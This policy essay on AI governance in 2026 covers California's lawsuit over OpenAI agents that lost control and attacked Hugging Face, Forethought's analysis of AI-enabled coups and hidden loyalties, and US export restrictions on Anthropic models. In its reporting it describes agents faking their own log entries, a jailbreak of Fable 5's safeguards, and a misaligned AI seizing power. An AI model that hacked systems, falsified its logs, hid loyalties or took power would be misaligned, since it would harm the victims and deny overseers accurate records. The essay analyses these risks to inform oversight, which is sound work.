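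The fines could be trivial. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. They would owe much more if a court counted each misled customer as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

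A court order to improve monitoring would matter more than the fines. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of events through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

California had a financial reason not to sue OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued anyway, but he is elected, and Californians still have the leverage over their government that Drago and Laine expect people to lose.

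Other authorities are further behind. Fifteen states have told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Florida has asked a court to stop the company from working on frontier models without outside oversight (Tom's Hardware, "California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks"). In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

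### Promises without penalties

On 29 September several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

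The companies still have reasons to comply. The administration showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw its models. Public promises can also have legal consequences. Bonta's case relies partly on the claim that OpenAI's assurances about testing were false, and a company that signed the accord and ignored it might face a similar claim.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is vaguer. The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. With a prompt alert, Australia could have learned of its breach weeks earlier, but the Call sets no deadline for sending one. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

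### Months of delay and new models every few months

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the break-in and published a full report after 46 days. California served its subpoena after 81 days and sued after 128 days. By 5 December, 147 days after the break-in, no court or regulator had publicly ordered OpenAI to change how it tests models.

Developers released new models in the meantime. OpenAI's August report described Astra as an upcoming model, and by early December GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the strongest models available to the public. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. A court that rules in 2027 will therefore be judging tests of models that OpenAI has already replaced, but an order to monitor all testing would also cover the newer models.

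The fastest changes were voluntary. Within weeks, OpenAI paused some training and began requiring monitoring of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI could also drop these rules quickly, especially if it feared falling behind a rival.

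### Learning from what companies reveal

Several developments suggest that institutions are learning quickly. Outside researchers were at OpenAI eight days after it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and within four months two leading laboratories had agreed to give outside researchers continuing access. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53, and Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack.

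But nearly all of this learning started with information that a company chose to share. Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI. Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, less than a quarter of that figure, although the two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident. Hugging Face is the main exception, because it detected the attack without OpenAI's help. The operators of a statistics portal on an old government system could not do the same.

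Institutions have therefore improved more at investigating known incidents than at finding unknown ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. Such logs would be most useful to regulators with a legal right to read them, because companies could then no longer decide alone which incidents to disclose.

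## Seizure of power by a few people with exclusive access to AI

A regulator can use its legal powers to restrain an AI company only if its own government obeys the law. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company could use AI to seize control of a country with few or no human supporters, even in an established democracy.

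Solving alignment would not remove this danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats a takeover by whoever controls superintelligent AI as a separate problem from a takeover by AI itself. An AI system that does exactly what its user wants will help a user who wants to abolish elections, unless its developers have trained it to refuse.

### Why numbers matter

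Rulers depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, any of whom can hinder a seizure of power by refusing to help. In 1973, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. A third official dismissed him, but the refusals helped turn the public against Nixon, who resigned the next year.

If a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 10 per cent for 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. If AI did the work of 990 of the 1,000, the chance that nobody refuses would rise from about 1 in 23,000 to about 9 in 10.

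In practice, soldiers influence one another's decisions to refuse, and few want to resist a coup that seems to have succeeded already. Suppose that nine times in ten the plot looks certain to succeed, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of refusing. One time in ten it looks doomed, and the chance is 9.1 per cent. The average chance is still 1 per cent, but a plot that needs 1,000 people now meets at least one refusal 67 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a plot that needs 10.

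Very small forces have sometimes taken over countries. Forethought cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. Many more soldiers could have stopped them but stood aside. Plotters therefore need some people to act and many others to do nothing, and AI could affect both groups.

Copies of one AI model are even less independent than soldiers. If they all respond alike to an order and the model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the whole workforce has a 99 per cent chance of obeying a plotter. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse 99 per cent of the time, the whole workforce will probably refuse. AI could therefore be a weaker or stronger check than human conscience, depending on its training. Real copies vary somewhat. For example, not all of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

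### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

One of the three risk factors Forethought's report identifies is that institutions might openly build AI systems that obey their leader. This could happen without a plot, since a president or chief executive has real authority and can reasonably expect staff to follow instructions. For example, an army rushing to match a rival might buy AI systems trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. That omission might not matter until the head of state gave an illegal order.

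AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while working for somebody else. Davidson and his colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies best placed to arrange this, especially if AI has replaced the engineers who might have noticed. One generation of AI could then pass the loyalty on to the next, and eventually to systems that governments buy. In April 2025, they thought it would be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model without being noticed, partly because of the technical work involved. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so fewer people may see how a model is made.

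The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, which arises when a few officials or executives keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps on security grounds. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. Each could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American employee, so a million of them would work as many hours as nearly five million people. A president with sole access to such a workforce could get far better legal and political advice than the legislature or the courts. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, because auditors would have to examine systems more capable than their own.

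### Coups and takeovers by elected leaders

People inside the state can seize power by removing its leader, or the leader can dismantle the checks on his own power. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) and the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* count coups. *Polarization versus Democracy* (Svolik, 2019) compares coups with takeovers by elected leaders, and *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) counts takeovers by leaders of every kind.

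| Dataset | What it counts | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powell and Thyne** | Open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the chief executive | 1950–2010 | 457 attempts, of which 227 held power for at least seven days |
| **Cline Center** | Coups, including failures and conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 472 carried out, 408 failed attempts, 281 conspiracies |
| **Svolik** | Countries that lost Freedom House's rating of "Free" or "Partly Free" | 1973–2018 | 197 downgrades, including 88 executive takeovers and 46 military coups |
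| **Baturo and Tolstrup** | Expansions of power by sitting leaders, in democracies and autocracies | 1918–2019 | 495 events involving 279 leaders in 132 countries |

About half of coup attempts succeed, but this figure leaves out plots that collapsed because nobody would join. If we include the conspiracies recorded by the Cline Center, the success rate falls from 54 to 41 per cent, and plots that nobody discovered are still missing. We therefore can't tell from the data how often refusal has prevented a coup, which we would need to know to estimate the effect of AI on coups.

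They also include few cases from rich democracies. Europe had only 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts. *Why Democracies Survive* concludes that electoral democracy is likely to last in wealthy states, with a few exceptions such as Turkey. Coups continue elsewhere, and Powell and Thyne's data now include an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

Forethought's warning about established democracies therefore rests on an argument about how AI would change them. That argument is strongest if these countries have been safe because soldiers and officials would refuse to help anyone seize power, since AI could replace them. If they have been safe because prosperous citizens see little to gain from overthrowing the system, that protection might survive automation, at least while prosperity is widely shared.

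Takeovers by elected leaders are a better guide to how AI might be used to seize power. Svolik finds that they account for four in five democratic breakdowns since the 2000s. These leaders already have the authority to buy AI systems and use them in government. But they have usually needed support from voters and a cooperative legislature. In survey experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, Svolik and his collaborators found that candidates lost up to 35 per cent of their vote share for backing an undemocratic measure. The penalty was smaller when voters were sharply divided, because many would have had to vote for a party they disliked in order to punish the candidate.

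These takeovers happen in small steps, which, according to *Backsliding* (2021), divide the opposition because its members can't agree on when a leader has gone too far. But the slow pace also gives voters several chances to remove him. *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections held while leaders were eroding democracy. The leader lost 22 of 54 in countries that were still democracies but only 8 of 51 in autocracies. This gap suggests that voters are more likely to remove a leader if they act early, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

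AI could shorten the time opponents have to stop a leader from seizing power. Freedom House downgraded Hungary to "Partly Free" after Viktor Orbán had governed for two terms, and Turkey to "Not Free" after Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led the country for more than a decade. Both leaders took this long partly because they had to find loyal people for courts, ministries and electoral commissions. A president who could fill thousands of official posts with obedient AI systems might take control of these institutions between two elections.

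### Rival developers, leaks and cautious armies

Critics could object that no small group will have exclusive access to AI. If several companies have similar models, one company's AI can examine another's, and the opposition can buy advice as good as the president's. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic released competing models within months of each other. Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) forecasts the opposite danger, in which powerful AI spreads so widely that slow governments lose control and private organisations take over much of their work.

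Forethought accepts that the risk is much higher with a single leading developer, but replies that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does most AI research, and that senior officials might gain privileged access to several companies' models at once. The spread of AI wouldn't prevent the concentration of power in private hands either. *AI and Leviathan* forecasts individuals as powerful as today's large corporations.

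A plot might also leak if people inside a company or ministry noticed something wrong and told a journalist or a court. Replacing them with AI would remove these witnesses, but the plot would have to begin while many of them were still at work, so leaks are a real obstacle. Noticing is not enough, though, if the people in charge don't learn what the signs mean, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

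Armies may be slow to give AI control of weapons, which would leave human soldiers able to resist a coup. Davidson and his colleagues expect military rivalry to speed up adoption, especially in a crisis, and point out that small forces have carried out coups before. But those forces won because others stood aside, and a mostly human army might not do that for a leader backed only by machines. Slow military adoption offers less protection, however, against an elected leader who automates the civil service and doesn't need troops.

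A comment on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* points out that anyone who seizes power through AI must trust it completely, with few people left to keep it under control. If the AI were misaligned, it could then take power for itself. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but it would make anyone reckless enough to go ahead more dangerous to everybody else.

### Rules on whom AI obeys

Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties or get around a company's security. Obeying the law is not enough, because inserting a hidden loyalty may be legal. It is also unclear what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim the law is on their side. Training it to defer to the court would resolve this but would give a few judges control of the AI systems, whereas human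 soldiers today would probably ignore a court that declared itself the government.

For military AI, the report suggests that no single person should control enough systems to stage a coup. Orders could pass through human officers, each in charge of a small group of machines, or several senior officials could have to approve them. The details of an approval rule matter. Suppose each official has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an illegal order, and a 5 per cent chance of being out of reach when a lawful one is urgent:

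| Approval needed from | Illegal order goes through | Too few officials in reach for a lawful order |
|---|---|---|
| **One official** | 20% | 5% |
| **All three of three** | 0.8% | 14% |
| **Any three of five** | 5.8% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three officials to approve an order gives the best protection against an illegal one but would often delay a lawful one. Requiring any three of five protects better against illegal orders than relying on one official, and delays lawful orders less. But these figures depend on the officials deciding independently. A president who could appoint all five would choose people who agree with him, so the rule works only if different institutions choose them.

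The report also proposes, more tentatively, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and off-switches that do not depend on an AI system's judgement. Companies could write such limits into their contracts with governments, which could not then change them alone. Competition weakens this safeguard because a company that insisted on strict terms might lose the contract to a less strict competitor.

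A determined leader might remove many of these rules. Forethought's researchers reply that some would-be rulers are opportunists who would try to seize power only if it looked easy. They also think powerful people have a reason to agree on limits now, while none of them knows who will be able to seize power.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty, because a model with one would also try to pass. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to examine the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it and the record of who changed that code.

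By late 2026, the outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI had come closer to this kind of access. But AI agents can fake entries in their own logs, as OpenAI's agents did, so auditors would need copies that the systems they were auditing could not alter.

Armies could reduce their dependence on audits by buying AI from several developers. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of supplying systems with a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Using three developers is safer only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones, and if a third of the force is too little for a coup. If all three developers used the same company's AI to design their systems, those systems could share one hidden loyalty, and the chance that the whole force was compromised would go back up to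 10 per cent.

### Sharing access within a country

MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to keep access to frontier AI, and argue that countries should set up the necessary institutions before AI greatly speeds up research. Forethought would vary access according to what the AI can do:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| **Strategic advice** | The public where possible, otherwise many groups, including all political parties |
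| **AI research** | The developer's employees and auditors |
| **Cybersecurity** | People who protect critical systems first, and others later |
| **Weapons development** | Few users, overseen by several government bodies |

Oversight by several bodies already has some practical value. In 2026 California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI separately, so neither could have ended both investigations by dropping its own. But the executive branch can restrict access to AI by itself, as the US administration did in June when it made a company withdraw its models.

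Sharing access conflicts with a common proposal for making AI development safer, which is to reduce the number of developers. In the race models, having fewer developers usually reduces the pressure to cut corners. Merging all of a country's developers into one national project would end the domestic race, but it would also give whoever ran the project exclusive access and leave no comparable developer to check its work.

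Forethought would therefore avoid a single project unless other dangers made it necessary. If a government created one anyway, legislators and courts should oversee it, and several organisations should be able to sell access to its models. Ideally, allied countries should also help oversee it, because a president could not dismiss them as easily as his own officials. But a government that centralised AI to stay ahead of other countries would be reluctant to let foreigners inspect the project.

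## Unequal access between countries: the US model restrictions of 2026

In June 2026, the United States cut foreign citizens off from the two most capable AI models on the market without giving their governments a say. Most users had access again within three weeks, but governments that relied on American AI had seen how quickly they could lose it.

### From a voluntary framework to a worldwide ban

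On 2 June President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could show certain models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorise anyone to require a licence.

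Ten days later the Commerce Department required one from Anthropic. Most of these dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **9 June** | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders |
| **12 June** | Commerce requires a licence before any foreigner can use either model, and Anthropic disables both for everyone |
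| **23 June** | An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sues |
| **26 June** | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to selected partners |
| **30 June** | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| **1 July** | Anthropic restores access |
| **9 July** | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |

The order covered only foreigners, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. Even parts of the NSA reportedly lost Mythos 5, according to GovCon Wire. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and agencies got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. The public was without Fable 5 for 19 days.

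Foreign organisations waited longer than US ones for access to Mythos 5. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries an earlier version, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). But in the second half of July, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* found that only approved US institutions could use Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still asking for Mythos at the start of July and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

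OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without a formal order. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to do so, and that it doesn't want such a process to become the default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. Most customers waited 13 days for access. Sam Altman later called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

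### The government's reasons and its critics

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. US officials feared that hostile users could do the same. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

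Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the exploit. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic's tests are right, the filter removed little danger, since an attacker could use another model.

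The legal basis was also weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends companies confidential letters requiring a licence for particular exports, often of chip-making equipment to named Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

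It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user in Paris sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and by 2026 Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the government's best reply, which is that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a model's answers, a practice called distillation. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes work out its source code.

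Commerce did not have other departments review the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export controls, told Congress that the law did not require such a review and that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already questioned this and asked whether Commerce had tested rival models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

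The Commerce Department took a product off the world market in one evening, whereas state and federal investigators were still gathering evidence about OpenAI's rogue agents months after the attack on Hugging Face. In June, the department had ample power to act but no published standard for using that power. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

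Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore considers the framework voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in October, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

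### Who has the chips and who uses AI

The United States could cut off so many people because its companies run most frontier AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the country had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a sample of AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the sample's computing power, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The sample covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and may miss Chinese machines in particular.

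Few governments can afford to catch up. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, notes that Meta plans to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent computers, or $15 billion a year, which is about as much as Rwanda's economy produces annually.

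AI use is more evenly spread than computing power. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in richer countries used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in poorer ones. The gap had grown from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. These figures probably understate the difference in benefits, because they count someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who runs agents all day.

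Shamir argues that the June restrictions did Europe little immediate harm, because other models could do most of the same work and few European public services depended on American AI. He expects much more harm if Europe is shut out for longer while the gap between American models and the alternatives widens. He proposes building data centres that American developers need, so that cutting Europe off would hurt them too. A comment on his article points out that the June order applied to Anthropic wherever its computers were, so hosting them would give Europe bargaining power but no control over access.

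### Chinese models that nobody can switch off

Open-weight models offer more direct protection, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever its developer or a government decides. The best ones are Chinese. In May 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review. In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months old. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard that month, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, although one leaderboard is weak evidence of overall ability.

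Chinese models handle about 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude go to them directly, so Chinese models' share of all AI use is probably much lower.

A ministry in Ghana could run such a model on its own computers and be safe from a letter like the one Anthropic received, but it would still need chips, electricity and engineers. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the ministry's copy would keep working but fall further behind, so this protection would weaken.

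American companies use these models too. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record describes in "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen". Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs accept that the models are cheap, easy to customise and good, but they call reliance on them a security risk, partly because companies that build products around a model could need years to remove it. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

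China can't switch off a copy of a Chinese model that runs on an American company's own computers, and the company need not send any data abroad. But the company can't easily inspect the model for hidden behaviour or weaknesses. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This shows poor security in one company's models, but it is not evidence of sabotage. The June restrictions made the chairs' problem worse by giving companies another reason to choose models that Washington cannot withdraw.

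### What poorer countries could lose

Access to good models would not by itself protect poorer countries from AI's economic effects. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse much of these countries' gains from world trade. Many of them grew by selling work that would have cost more in rich countries. Once a machine does the work, low wages are no longer an advantage, and the profits go to whoever owns the machine.

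A country might earn $10 billion a year by running call centres for foreign companies. If an American AI developer then charged $2 billion for the same work, the foreign companies would save $8 billion, and the country would lose all $10 billion unless its workers found something else to sell. If its government had collected 15 per cent of that income in tax, it would lose $1.5 billion a year in revenue just as former call-centre workers needed help.

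The government can't easily tax the winners, since both the developer and its customers are abroad. In a single country, workers who lose their jobs can at least vote on how to tax the companies that replaced them. The token tax proposed in *Position* would not help, because the revenue would go to the customer's country and businesses would be exempt. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want international rules that share the gains, but rich countries would have to agree to them.

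*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), by Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, estimates that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The estimate is based on how many jobs AI could affect, how well prepared each country is, and how much access it has to the technology.

Poorer countries can still gain a lot from AI that their own people use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without one. The study did not show that patients recovered better, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, helped run the study. Clinics with few specialists may have more to gain from such a tool than hospitals with many.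 They would lose it if the supplier's government withdrew access.

### Why the same delay costs more when progress speeds up

The harm from waiting depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. If its ability doubles every *d* months, a user who waits *m* months for each new model falls behind by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/*d*</sup>. Measuring ability by the length of task that AI can complete, this is how far ahead people with immediate access would be:

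| Delay | Ability doubles every 6 months | Ability doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| **19 days** | 7% | 16% |
| **30 days** | 12% | 26% |
| **6 months** | 100% | 300% |

If the newest model can do a 16-hour task, people whose access is six months behind can give their model an 8-hour task in the slower case and only a 4-hour task in the faster one. If progress doubles in speed, governments would have to halve the delay to keep the gap the same. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is some evidence for the faster case.

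By this measure, the 19 days in June were a small loss. A 30-day wait before every release would matter more, because the gap would reopen with each release. The effect on open-weight models is harder to predict. Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up research, so their lag might shrink from six months to three while the gap in ability stays the same.

### The case for restricting access

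Limiting access makes the most sense when a model can do something dangerous that no other model can, and when defenders use the delay to prepare. If banks and power companies get access to a model that finds software flaws 30 days before criminals get access, they can repair many of those flaws first. The executive order's voluntary framework follows this logic. The June letter fits this logic less well because it took Mythos 5 away from defenders too.

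A national list of trusted users also leaves out foreign defenders. A fix to widely used software protects everybody who installs it, but a flaw in a French hospital's own booking system stays open if only American organisations can use the best model to look for flaws.

Restrictions might slow rival countries too, by making distillation harder, but they could also help those countries. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models could slow US innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing ones. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) adds that the market value of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on worldwide adoption. Both effects would grow if foreign customers expected further cut-offs. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if the US government could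 turn them off overnight.

### The case for wider access and the nuclear comparison

The main argument for wider access is that it stops one state or company from dominating the rest, much as shared access within a country makes it harder for a few people to seize power. The economist Kaushik Basu makes a version of this argument in Mint, noting that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them. He argues that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had the bomb, and that the same may be true of AI. He therefore sees no reason for the United States to develop AI as fast as it can, even without an agreement with China.

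The history supports his argument less than it seems to. The United States kept its monopoly until August 1949 but used no atomic bomb in war after 1945, even when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin. The bombings of 1945 also came at the end of a world war, so monopoly was not their only cause. Having two nuclear powers brought its own dangers, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a false alarm in 1983 that a Soviet officer chose not to report as an attack.

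Nuclear deterrence also works because a state that launches a missile can expect one in return. A victim that can't identify its attacker can't threaten to retaliate, and Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. Deterrence is even weaker against a criminal group with a downloaded model and no territory to defend. Even with nuclear weapons, where deterrence is stronger, most governments signed a treaty to stop more countries from getting them.

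Basu's argument is more convincing as a case for having several powers that can check one another than for giving everyone the most capable models. But having more developers can increase the pressure to cut corners on safety. A balance of powers also offers little protection to countries without their own AI, since nuclear parity did not stop the superpowers from intervening in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Basu worries most about a few very rich people using AI to rule the world, and a rival state's AI might not restrain them. He proposes taxing their wealth and giving the money to people on low incomes.

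Governments can widen access through either hosted or open-weight models. When people abroad use a model on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for criminal use and block it, which is partly why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. But these users depend on the developer and its government. Open-weight models remove that dependence, but they also remove the safeguards. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control once they publish the weights. Hosted access is therefore better for a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computers, while open weights suit models whose abilities are already widely available.

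Hosted access would be more dependable if governments had to follow known rules before cutting it off. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to write such rules into law so that they also bind the next administration. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June, which could give allies early access to new models. Countries outside the group would need some other guarantee, such as contracts that require notice before a cut-off and continued access to the previous model. Continued access would help because a clinic in Nairobi, for example, could cope far more easily with an older assistant than with none.
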